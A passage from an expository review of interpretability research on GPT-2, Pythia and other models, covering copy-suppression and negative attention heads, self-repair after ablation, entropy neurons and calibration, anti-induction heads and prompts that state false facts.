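Ahmad and colleagues tested their claim that later components already oppose a signal before anyone removes it. They weakened the signal gradually, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the opposite signal (λ = −1), and fitted each later component's contribution with a straight line:

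E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If a component switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then rise sharply. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, straight lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call components with negative slopes counterweights. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

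The equation also shows how negative heads and backup heads could be more alike than they look. These two heads are invented:

| Head | own | γ | With the signal | Without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | +0.2 | −1.7 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Backup head | +1.0 | −0.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

The contributions of the negative head and the backup head both fall as the copying signal grows, and they differ mostly in what they contribute without it. The negative head's contribution becomes slightly positive when the signal disappears, as L10H7's did after the knockout. The backup head contributes almost nothing in the intact model, although it already responds to the signal.

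The idea of opposition that is already present fits negative heads well, but it fits backup heads less naturally. A backup head's opposition doesn't show in its direct effect because the head's own contribution cancels it. A straight line also doesn't show the mechanism, since a head's slope can be negative either because the head suppresses the predicted word or because it avoids copying it.

In a preliminary result from *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair after removing L9H9 grew roughly linearly and then changed abruptly as GPT-2 was trained further on IOI sentences. The result covers only one head and measures self-repair in logits, not as a share of the head's direct effect. If the extra training strengthened L9H9, later heads would have more to compensate for, so self-repair in logits could grow even if those heads responded in the same way as before.

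### Less repair in larger models

The most detailed breakdown so far comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They removed heads that copy the right name, which they call retrieval heads, and divided the result into parts that add up exactly:

H = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and H is the actual fall in the logit difference. R is the suppression that the copy suppression heads no longer apply, B is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

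In GPT-2 XL, the copy suppression heads normally take 0.41 logits from the right answer, about 9% of the logit difference. Zero-ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads reduced this suppression by 0.32 logits. The other components added 0.51, and the total repair was 0.97, which leaves about 0.14 attributable to normalisation.

If we leave out normalisation, the copy suppression heads account for 39% of this repair, the same as in GPT-2 Small, though the exact match is partly luck. When Gupta and colleagues removed twenty or more heads, the copy suppression heads' share fell to a third or less, and other components contributed the rest. This makes sense because a suppressing head can restore at most what it was removing, unless its effect turns positive.

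They then compared Pythia models of different sizes. Removing the same number of heads damages some models more than others, so they estimated what would happen in each model if the removed heads had contributed exactly 0.5 logits.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal suppression, as a share of the logit difference | about 25% | about 5% |
| Loss remaining after suppression eases | about 27% | nearly 90% |
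| Final change in the logit difference | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |

The smallest model recovered completely and ended up slightly better at the task, while about three quarters of the damage remained in the largest. This is mainly because the larger model applies much less suppression, so it has less to release. Its backup heads also compensate less. In a separate comparison, the net response of the other attention heads offset about 80% of the remaining loss in the 410M model and about 9% in the 12B model.

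The researchers might have missed weak copy suppression heads in the larger models, but this wouldn't explain the result. Any suppression released by a head they missed would count towards B, and the total repair would stay the same.

Gupta and colleagues also found self-repair when they degraded heads instead of removing them. They stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Self-repair is therefore not just a result of replacing a head's output with an artificial value.

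If larger models repair less, removing a copying head from one of them should give a result closer to the head's direct effect than it would in GPT-2 Small. Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 Small barely reduced its performance on the task.

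## Negative heads and the model's confidence

Suppressing a word that the model is about to predict also makes the model less confident. Wang and colleagues had guessed that negative heads hedge against confident mistakes, but didn't test this. McDougall and colleagues measured how each head in GPT-2 Small affects the model's confidence, and the negative heads stood out.

### Why lowering a likely answer can reduce the loss

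Suppose, as an invented example, that earlier heads copy a word from the context and give it a probability of 95%, but in contexts like this the copied word is right only 80% of the time. A suppressing head then lowers its probability to 80%. If we treat all other words as a single outcome, the cross-entropy loss changes as follows:

| Probability of the copied word | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
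|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |

Suppression raises the loss by 0.17 in four cases out of five and lowers it by 1.39 in the fifth, so the average loss falls by 0.14. The reduction is the same if the other outcomes are thousands of words, because lowering one logit multiplies the probability of every other word by the same factor, here four.

In general, if the word is right with frequency q and the model gives it probability p, the average loss is

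L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. Suppression can therefore go too far. Lowering the word to 60% would raise the average loss again, to 0.59. It also depends on how reliable the copying is, since going from 95% to 80% only helps if the copied word is right less than about 89% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory predicting that a model trained with cross-entropy loss will be calibrated on data like its training data if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The theory also predicts that reinforcement learning after the initial training can break calibration, as can reasoning at length before answering. GPT-2 Small had neither, so we should expect it to be fairly well calibrated. The theory doesn't identify which components are responsible for calibration.

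### Each head's effect on entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are:

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t), summed over all tokens t.

The entropy of the model's prediction is also the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were accurate. In the example, the entropy is 0.20 when the model gives the copied word a probability of 95%, but the actual loss is 0.64, so the model is overconfident. At 80%, both are 0.50.

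McDougall and colleagues calculated the entropy of GPT-2 Small's output with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, which makes sense because a model has to concentrate probability on a few likely words to predict well. L10H7 stands out for raising it, and L11H10 and L8H10 also have noticeable effects. (L8H10 is one of the S-inhibition heads from the IOI task, but the researchers count it as a negative head here.)

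This is weak evidence for hedging. A head that lowers the logits of likely words will usually raise the entropy, so the result mostly follows from copy suppression. Entropy also doesn't depend on which word actually comes next, and a head could raise it by adding noise.

### The overconfidence score

The second measurement does account for whether the model is right. It starts from a calibration curve, which groups predictions by the probability the model gave them and shows how often those in each group are correct. For a perfectly calibrated model, the curve is a diagonal line, because predictions made with 70% probability are correct 70% of the time.

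McDougall and colleagues turned this curve into a single number:

1. Subtract the perfect calibration curve from the model's curve. Call the difference d(p).
2. Do the same for a perfectly overconfident model, which only makes predictions with absolute certainty. Call this difference c(p).
3. Measure how closely d resembles c, using a normalised inner product.

One formula that fits their description is

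score = ∫ d(p) c(p) dp / ∫ c(p)² dp.

The score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model, 1 for a perfectly overconfident one and negative for one that is underconfident overall. To find a head's effect, the researchers removed its direct contribution, recalculated the score and reversed the sign of the change. L10H7 again stood out, here for reducing overconfidence. L11H10 and L8H10 also reduced it, but to a lesser degree, while most other heads increased it.

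McDougall and colleagues add that removing L10H7's direct effect moves the model from net overconfident to net underconfident. Both versions of the paper include this claim, but it contradicts their chart. If L10H7 reduces overconfidence, removing it should make the model more overconfident. They probably reversed the two states, in which case GPT-2 Small is slightly underconfident with the head and overconfident without it. Either way, the score crosses zero, so the head changes it by more than the intact model's net error.

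A model can have a net score near zero and still be poorly calibrated, because overconfidence in one range of probabilities can cancel out underconfidence in another.

Both measurements also remove only the direct effect. L11H10 partly makes up for the loss of L10H7, so the total effect on confidence is probably smaller.

### Calibration as a by-product

Even if the head does improve calibration, that might not be why it exists. When L10H7 stops the model from repeating "love" after "All's fair in love and", it corrects a mistake, which would also improve calibration by removing a confident wrong prediction. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration result may be incidental in this way.

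A simpler remedy for general overconfidence is to shrink all the logits. Temperature scaling does this after training by fitting a single number on held-out data and rescaling every prediction by it (*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, 2026). L10H7 instead attends to particular words in the context, which suggests that it addresses a problem specific to copied words.

### Three theories of why negative heads form

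McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative.

**Overconfidence.** As in the hedging hypothesis, negative heads might form to restrain predictions that are already nearly certain, where more confidence would reduce the loss only slightly if the prediction is right but increase it a lot if it is wrong. The entropy and calibration results support this theory, but they are also compatible with the other two. The researchers suggest looking at the texts where the head reduces the loss most, ideally in versions of the model saved just as the head was forming, to check whether the wrong word really had a probability close to 100%.

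Negative heads may form to correct naive copying by earlier heads. Because most words tend to recur within a text, early heads might learn to copy them indiscriminately, for example by completing "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war". The proposed test is to check whether negative heads appear in training at the same time as copying by other heads.

The idea that negative heads correct naive copying overlaps with the overconfidence theory, because indiscriminate copying gives copied words too much probability. But naive copying could be worth correcting even if the model gave the wrong word a probability of only 40%, a level at which more confidence in a correct prediction would still help considerably.

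**Tied embeddings.** Because GPT-2 Small's embeddings are tied, a token's raw embedding, if left unchanged in the residual stream, would raise that token's own logit by

u(t) · u(t) = ‖u(t)‖²,

ignoring normalisation. Negative heads could form to suppress the resulting tendency to repeat the current word. In that case, tokens should often attend to themselves in these heads early in training, which is the test that the researchers propose.

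Of the models studied, GPT-2 Small and the Stanford GPT models had the strongest negative heads, and all of them have tied embeddings. Pythia models, which don't have tied embeddings, also showed copy suppression, but it was weaker. Tied embeddings therefore can't be necessary for copy suppression, although they might make the heads stronger.

All three theories can explain why L10H7 mostly doesn't suppress function words, so these words don't help us choose between the theories. There is little reason for early heads to copy them. These words' unembedding vectors are also short, which makes ‖u(t)‖² small and may lead to less confident predictions.

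The trained head's behavior may also reveal little about why the head formed. McDougall and colleagues point out that the head could have formed for some other reason and only later started suppressing related forms, such as "prison" after "prisons".

### Neurons that suppress the current word

Like negative attention heads, MLP neurons can remove a prediction. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied the MLP neurons of OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They found many neurons that respond to particular tokens or short sequences. The outputs of these neurons promote likely next tokens but also explicitly remove information about the token that activated them.

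According to the tied-embedding theory, negative heads stop the model from repeating the current token. A neuron can do this without attention because the current token is already at its position. If GPT-2 Small has such neurons, it would have less need for an attention head to do this. L10H7's ability to attend to earlier tokens is more useful for suppressing those tokens.

### Entropy neurons

Another group of neurons, called entropy neurons, changes the model's confidence without favouring or opposing any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines six of them in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. These neurons have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, which is strange because training penalises large weights.

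About a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream have almost no effect on any logit when multiplied by the unembedding. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. This increases the residual stream's norm, so the final normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

An invented example with three words, whose logits start at 4, 3 and 0, shows how this differs from copy suppression:

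| Change | "love" | "war" | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| A head lowers the logit of "love" by 1.5 | 37% | 60% | 3% |
| The normalisation halves every logit | 57% | 35% | 8% |

The head and rescaling both make the model less confident in "love", but only the head changes the top prediction, because rescaling keeps the words in the same order of probability.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated the neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text, once normally and once with the normalisation scale frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the entropy neurons it removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution also freezes the scale, so it would make these neurons look almost irrelevant.

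The evidence of hedging is stronger for one of them, neuron 2378 in layer 11, than for L10H7. When Stolfo and colleagues prevented its activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose sharply on some confident mistakes. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron limited the loss.

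The same neuron also responds to copying. The researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens, which makes the second copy easy to predict. Limiting the neuron's activation during the second copy reduced the entropy by up to 70%. Its activation fell substantially when they disabled L5H1, a head that continues repeated sequences, and fell further when they also disabled two similar heads. GPT-2 Small therefore has at least two ways to limit copying, one that lowers the probability of the copied word and one that lowers the model's confidence in general.

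Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When Pythia-410M is uncertain, its predictions move towards overall token frequencies. One neuron pushes predictions in this direction by suppressing common tokens, because the model otherwise predicts them even more often than their frequency justifies. These neurons act directly on the logits, but they would barely change the logit difference between two equally common names.

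### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons act through the normalisation, they should have no effect without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this in their retrained versions of GPT-2. Mean-ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

That version was also more overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034 from what was presumably 0.019. The paper gives the original value as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues think the lost neurons alone cannot explain an increase this large. Retraining with the normalisation still in place also weakened the neurons, so not all of the change comes from removing it.

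### Confidence in larger and newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for a link between entropy neurons and copying in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models a false statement, such as one placing Paris in Italy, and then the beginning of the same statement to complete. In Phi-1.5, they mean-ablated 12 entropy neurons and compared the effect with that of ablating random sets of 12 neurons.

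When the model had originally given neither the true answer nor the one in the context, 2.5% of its answers switched to the one in the context, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. When it had given the true answer, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2%. The neurons seem to restrain copying, but they rarely determine whether the model gives a remembered fact or a copied one, as we should expect if they mostly preserve the order of the predictions. The overall effect was also less distinct from that of the random sets in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

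Confidence also changes over several layers. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the logit lens after each layer while models answered multiple-choice questions. On humanities questions, Phi-2's accuracy levelled off at layer 26, but its calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell in the last few layers. Late components therefore adjust confidence after the model's answers are mostly fixed. L10H7's position near the end of GPT-2 Small fits this pattern, but Joshi and colleagues didn't trace the fall in calibration error to individual heads.

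Further training can make a model overconfident again. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared entropy neurons in base models with those in versions trained to follow instructions. The neurons largely overlapped and had similar output weights, so Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a neuron with the same output weights could still be more or less active after training.

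Recent work also studies the confidence that models state in words, which differs from the probability they give to the next token. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found compact circuits that cause models to overstate their confidence. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* reports that Miao and Ungar (2026) found the direction governing calibration to be nearly orthogonal to the one governing stated confidence. A head like L10H7 may therefore have no effect on how confident a model claims to be.

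*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) sorts predictions into four classes by whether they are right and whether they are confident, then identifies heads that cause confident errors or fail to support correct answers. Suppressing these heads while the model runs improves calibration. Separating the classes matters because whether a head should raise or lower confidence may depend on whether the model is right.

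## The same heads on repeated random text and on prompts that state false facts

L10H7 and L11H10 look like specialists in names on the IOI task, but heads like these seem to specialise in something else on two other tasks. When random text repeats, some heads work against the model's correct prediction that the repetition will continue. When a prompt states a false fact, L10H7 and L11H10 make the model less likely to repeat it.

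Copy suppression predicts the heads' behaviour on both tasks, because in each case earlier heads predict a word that is already in the context. But for each task, a narrower explanation fits the results about as well.

### Heads that oppose induction

When token A appears again in a text, an induction head predicts token B, which followed A earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. In random text, B is likely only because it followed A before, so a head that predicts it can't be relying on grammar or on which words usually go together.

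The simplest version needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so B's position contains the information that A came before it. At the second A, the induction head uses this information to attend to B and raises B's logit.

Olsson and colleagues gave each attention head two scores. The prefix matching score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Induction heads score high on both. But in their language models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix matching scores and negative copying scores. Olsson and colleagues listed these heads among their unexplained observations, and McDougall and colleagues later called them anti-induction heads.

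The name suggests an induction head with the sign of its OV circuit reversed. Such a head would attend to B because B follows the earlier A, then lower B's logit. A copy suppression head would attend to B because induction heads in earlier layers had predicted B at the second A, and would then suppress it. The prefix matching score can't distinguish the two, because both attend to B.

### Comparing the two tasks across models

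McDougall and colleagues suspected that anti-induction was a case of copy suppression. They compared heads from GPT-2, Pythia and SoLU models (SoLU models use a different activation function in their MLPs). Each head got a score on repeated random text and another on IOI sentences:

anti-induction score = −(direct effect on the logit of B)

copy suppression score = −(direct effect on the logit of the IO name)

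A positive score means the head lowers the logit of the correct token, which L10H7 does on both tasks. Among the heads with positive scores on both, McDougall and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two scores, so heads that greatly lowered the logit of the correct name also tended to greatly lower that of the repeated token. They concluded that the same algorithm produces both behaviours.

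The correlation alone is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because some heads write much larger vectors than others. If several heads lowered both tokens for unrelated reasons, the heads with the largest outputs would still tend to have the highest scores on both tasks.

The agreement in sign is more informative, since a larger output doesn't change the sign of a head's effect. In a second comparison, McDougall and colleagues replaced the IOI sentences with OpenWebText. They kept only positions where the logit lens's top prediction was already in the context, and measured how each head's attention to that token affected the token's logit. None of the heads suppressed tokens on one task and promoted them on the other.

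Agreement in sign between the two scores is mostly evidence about the OV circuit. It can show that a head writes similar things on both tasks, but not that the same signal controls its attention.

Some heads also suppressed tokens on only one of the two tasks. A head with a high anti-induction score therefore may not suppress copying in ordinary text, and vice versa.

A better test would be to remove the induction heads' output from a later head's query and check whether that head's attention to B disappears. McDougall and colleagues ran the equivalent test on the name movers and L10H7 with IOI sentences. L10H7's weights also favour matching a predicted token with its earlier occurrence for almost the whole vocabulary, so it should work on random tokens too. Most of the other heads in the comparison could still be reversed induction heads.

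### Prompts that state a false fact

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training.

The 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 Small were based on CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements. Each prompt contained a false statement followed by an unfinished sentence, which the model could complete with either the true or the false word. Both words had to be single tokens, and the model was supposed to give the true one when it saw only the unfinished sentence. When the false statement came first, GPT-2 Small preferred the false word in 96% of cases.

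To see which heads were responsible, Ortu and colleagues used direct logit attribution at the last position to calculate, for each head,

Δ = (contribution to the false word's logit) − (contribution to the true word's logit).

The heads that most favoured the false word included L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the three name movers from the IOI circuit, and L10H10, one of their backups. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true word, accounting for 33% and 37% of the total negative contribution to Δ across all heads.

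Ortu and colleagues also checked the two words' logits separately. L10H7 contributed −1.13 to the false word's logit and L11H10 contributed −1.05, the lowest values of any heads in the model. Their contributions to the true word's logit were below the average for their layers. Both heads attended mainly to the false word in the first sentence. They therefore helped the true answer by lowering the false word's logit. Ortu and colleagues noted that this agreed with the work on copy suppression.

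Ablating both heads reduced GPT-2 Small's share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The share was low even with both heads intact, so at their normal strength they rarely stop the model from repeating the false statement.

### Scaling the heads' attention

Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention that L10H7 and L11H10 paid from the last position to the false word by a factor α. They did this after the softmax, so the attention to other words didn't shrink. With α = 5, the true word beat the false one in about 50% of cases, up from 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised the figure from 30% to about 50%.

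These are large effects from changing two or three attention values, but they don't show that the heads can identify false statements. The experimenters chose the false word's position and strengthened attention only there. Any head that makes the words it attends to less likely would then favour the true answer, even if it couldn't detect that the statement was false. The scaled attention weights can also add up to more than one, which never happens in normal use, so the experiment doesn't show how the heads usually behave.

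Scaling was less successful in an earlier study, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The study used prompts that contradicted what the model remembered about capital cities, and scaled one head that favoured the remembered city and another that favoured the city in the prompt. According to *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, strengthening the first head in Pythia-1.4B never raised the share of remembered answers above 20%. That paper suggests that Yu and colleagues scaled the head's attention to every position, which could explain some of the difference in results.

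### Replacing the false statement with a true one

In Ortu and colleagues' prompts, the word the model could copy was always false. A head that suppresses false statements and a head that suppresses any copied word should therefore behave the same way on them. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* separated the two explanations by putting the true word in the first sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by".

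Strengthening the heads by increasing α steadily lowered the share of true answers here. For GPT-2 Small, the share was below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. For Pythia-6.9B, it was also below 70% at α = 10, and the other answers were mostly "the" or "also". If the heads selected against false statements, strengthening them should have done little harm, so the researchers concluded that the heads suppress copying in general.

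This rules out the strictest version of selective suppression, in which the heads ignore true statements. Scaling multiplies existing attention, so it would have no effect if there were none. The heads must therefore attend to the true word and suppress it. They might still attend to it less than to a false one, because a large enough α could make even weak suppression visible. Comparing the heads' direct effects on true and false words at α = 1 would be a better test of partial selectivity.

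In GPT-2 Small, strengthening the heads changes many more answers when the statement is false than when it is true. This would happen even if the heads suppressed copied words regardless of truth, so it doesn't show that they are selective. When the statement is true, copying and memory both support the same word, so the heads have to lower that word's score much further before another word ranks first.

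The wording also matters. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* replaced the usual wording with sentences such as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The table shows how many true answers GPT-2 Small gave on 10,000 prompts when the attention of L10H7 and L11H10 to the false word was multiplied by α.

| First sentence | Second sentence | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
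| Usual | Usual | 65 | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| "Consider" | Usual | 506 | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 6 | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |

When the two sentences have the same structure, the model copies the false word more often and the heads need more strengthening to prevent it. This makes sense because a prompt with two matching sentences is also an induction task. In the iPhone prompt, "Google" follows the first "by", so induction heads should predict "Google" after the final "by". The experiments on false facts and on repeated random text therefore test much of the same behaviour.

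Ortu and colleagues found α = 5 to be the best of the values they tried, but in the replication shown in the table, α = 10 gives slightly more true answers with the original wording. As a control, *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* scaled randomly chosen heads in the same layers, with α up to 10. The model still mostly repeated the false word, so the increase in true answers depends on these two heads.

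### When the question contains the answer

The number of true answers is also a poor measure of how well GPT-2 Small recalls facts. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* found that the subject of the sentence contained the true answer in 62% of the model's prompts. For example, when the subject is "Nintendo DS Lite" or "Microsoft Office 2007", the model can name the company by copying the first word of the product's name.

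At α = 10, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer on 71% of the prompts that contained it and 23% of those that didn't. On 45% of the prompts without the true answer, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Suppressing "Google" helps the model output "Apple" only if "Apple" is the next most likely word. Pythia-6.9B depended less on having the true answer in the prompt. On prompts without it, scaling raised the model's share of true answers from about 30% to 40%.

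Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, another reproduction, found a similar result by rewriting the second sentence as a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". With this change alone, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer about as often as the false one. They then scaled the attention of L10H7 and L11H10 by five. (They call this an ablation, although it strengthens the heads.)

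| Answer | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| True word | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| False word | 2,171 | 175 |
| Another word | 0 | 1,403 |

The number of false answers fell by 1,996, but the number of true answers rose by only 593. Dotsinski and colleagues report a rise from 49.8% to 94% true answers because they leave out the third row. Across all 4,329 prompts, the share of true answers rose to 64%. This supports Ortu and colleagues' interpretation that the heads suppress the copied word without recalling the fact.

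### Failures to replicate and differences between domains

Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced most of the original findings in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B. The dataset was supposed to contain only facts the model could recall, but they found that the true word was the top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 unfinished sentences for GPT-2 Small and 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B.

A new set of 6,098 prompts included only those that GPT-2 Small could answer correctly without the false statement and that it answered with either the true or the false word after seeing the statement. Scaling the two heads raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, close to the original result, so the faulty filter doesn't explain the effect.

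The effect was weaker with some other opening words. Scaling raised the share of true answers from 1.9% to 30.8% when "Review" replaced "Redefine", and from 6.3% to 50.2% when "Validate" did.

The result also varied by subject. More than half of the original GPT-2 Small prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics. After scaling, the true word won in these two categories and in internet and telecoms, but the false word still won in the rest. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the important heads differ between domains. They acknowledge that they can't yet separate this from another possible cause, which is that the same heads suppress the false word everywhere but the true word wins mainly where the model can copy it from a product name.

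*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* provides more direct evidence of differences between domains, because it compared the heads' contributions to Δ. In GPT-2 Small, these contributions depended much more on the type of answer than on the type of subject, but those of the main heads kept the same sign in every category. This is compatible with general copy suppression, since earlier heads may predict some kinds of answer more strongly than others.

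Pythia-6.9B is harder to explain this way. L20H18, its strongest head for the true answer, had a negligible effect in some categories. L24H5 favoured the false word for locations and the true word for languages, which a head that suppresses every copied word shouldn't do. L24H5's average contribution was only 0.03, so an investigator looking at the whole dataset would probably have ignored it. The comparison covers only two models, from different families, so it can't show that heads specialise more as models grow.

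Dotsinski and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B, where they found one head that strongly favoured the false word but none that favoured the true word as strongly. Disabling that head, or scaling by five the two heads that most favoured the true word, only raised the share of true answers from 15% to at most 22%. The choice between the two words may depend on more heads in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

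### What each task would suggest by itself

The three tasks would lead an investigator to different conclusions about the same kind of head:

| Task | Word whose logit falls | Likely conclusion from this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| IOI sentences | The indirect object's name | The head opposes names |
| Repeated random text | The next token of the repeated sequence | The head is a reversed induction head |
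| False statements | The false answer | The head protects facts from false context |

Each conclusion fits its own task but conflicts with results from other tasks. A head that opposes only names would have little effect on random tokens. A reversed induction head would suppress the wrong word on the IOI task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the earlier "to" was followed by "the", so such a head would attend to "the" and would not suppress "Mary". A head that protects facts wouldn't suppress "Apple" after a true statement about the iPhone.

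Copy suppression explains all of these results for L10H7, and the analysis of the head's weights independently supports that explanation. The evidence for the heads in Pythia-6.9B is weaker. They suppress true words as well as false ones, but these experiments don't show what makes them attend to those words.

Whether L10H7 is useful also depends on the task. It pushes the model away from the right answer on IOI sentences and repeated random text, but toward it after a false statement. The last result depends on which answer is counted as right. The false-statement prompts begin with "Redefine", so an experimenter could reasonably have treated "Google" as correct, and L10H7 would then have looked harmful on all three tasks.

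## Suppressing heads in other models and during training

The detailed evidence for copy suppression comes from one head in one small model. McDougall and colleagues found heads with similar effects in larger models, but they say they don't know how those heads work. Other studies have found heads and whole attention layers that lower the logits of words in the context. On the IOI task, where L10H7 and L11H10 hurt performance, some of these help by lowering the logit of a wrong answer.

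### Negative heads in GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Medium is the next size up from GPT-2 Small, with 24 layers of 16 heads. In their 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues repeated L10H7's QK test on all 384 heads to see whether each head attends to a token when the model predicts it. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that worked most strongly against the right answer on IOI sentences.

Two heads picked at random would both be among those three only about once in 25,000 tries. The QK test uses only the model's weights, so this is good evidence that at least the attention step of copy suppression exists outside GPT-2 Small. The test missed the third negative head, perhaps because that head finds names in some other way, or because the idealised vectors are a poor match for its real inputs, as they partly are for L10H7.

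Negative heads can differ even between models of the same size. McDougall and colleagues looked briefly at Stanford GPT-2 Small E, a separately trained model with GPT-2 Small's design. One of its heads suppressed the IO name less when they ablated the name movers, as L10H7 does. But in the intact model, it attended equally to the IO name and the second mention of the subject. If it lowers both names' logits by similar amounts, it would barely affect the difference between them.

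### A head that lowers the wrong name

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium and found one active negative head, L19H1 (19.1 in their notation). One of their example sentences mentions Matthew and Robert together and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". L19H1 attends to the second "Robert" and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model answer "Matthew".

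They first used path patching, replacing each head's output with its output on a version where Matthew gives the ring. Replacing L19H1 reduced the logit difference more than replacing any other head. (Wang and colleagues used unrelated names, which only removes a head's contribution. Swapping the two names also makes the head push the wrong way, so the effects should be about twice as large, for name movers and suppressing heads alike.)

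Next, they compared the head's attention to each name with its output along that name's unembedding vector. The more L19H1 attended to the subject, the more negative its output was along the subject's unembedding vector. This comparison matters because a name mover could also have a large positive effect on the logit difference. The result also suggests that L19H1 isn't one of the preprint's three negative heads, since those opposed the right answer.

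L19H1 may not be a copy suppression head. Most of GPT-2 Medium's name movers come before it and predict "Matthew", so a head that attends to the predicted name should attend to "Matthew". When Merullo and colleagues patched paths into L19H1's queries, L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9 mattered most. Most of these heads are not among those that steer the name movers, and two of the three had no obvious attention pattern. L19H1 could still be responding to a weaker prediction of "Robert", but this experiment doesn't show what signal it receives.

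A second task, Colored Objects, makes general copy suppression look less likely. The model reads a worked example and then a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Although the model was predicting words from the context, L19H1 typically gave the colours less than 5% of its attention. Most of its attention went to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is idle.

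Merullo and colleagues then forced L19H1 to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| L19H1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Intervening on all four heads introduced no new mistakes. The result confirms that L19H1 lowers the model's prediction of whatever it attends to, including words that aren't names. The experimenters used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could have identified the wrong colours on its own.

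The inhibition heads correspond to GPT-2 Small's S-inhibition heads, which help mainly by steering the name movers. One of the inhibition heads, L12H3, also directly lowers the logits of the words it attends to. This direct effect is too small to explain the gain in accuracy, but it shows that a head can both steer other heads and suppress a word.

### Weaker suppression in Llama-2

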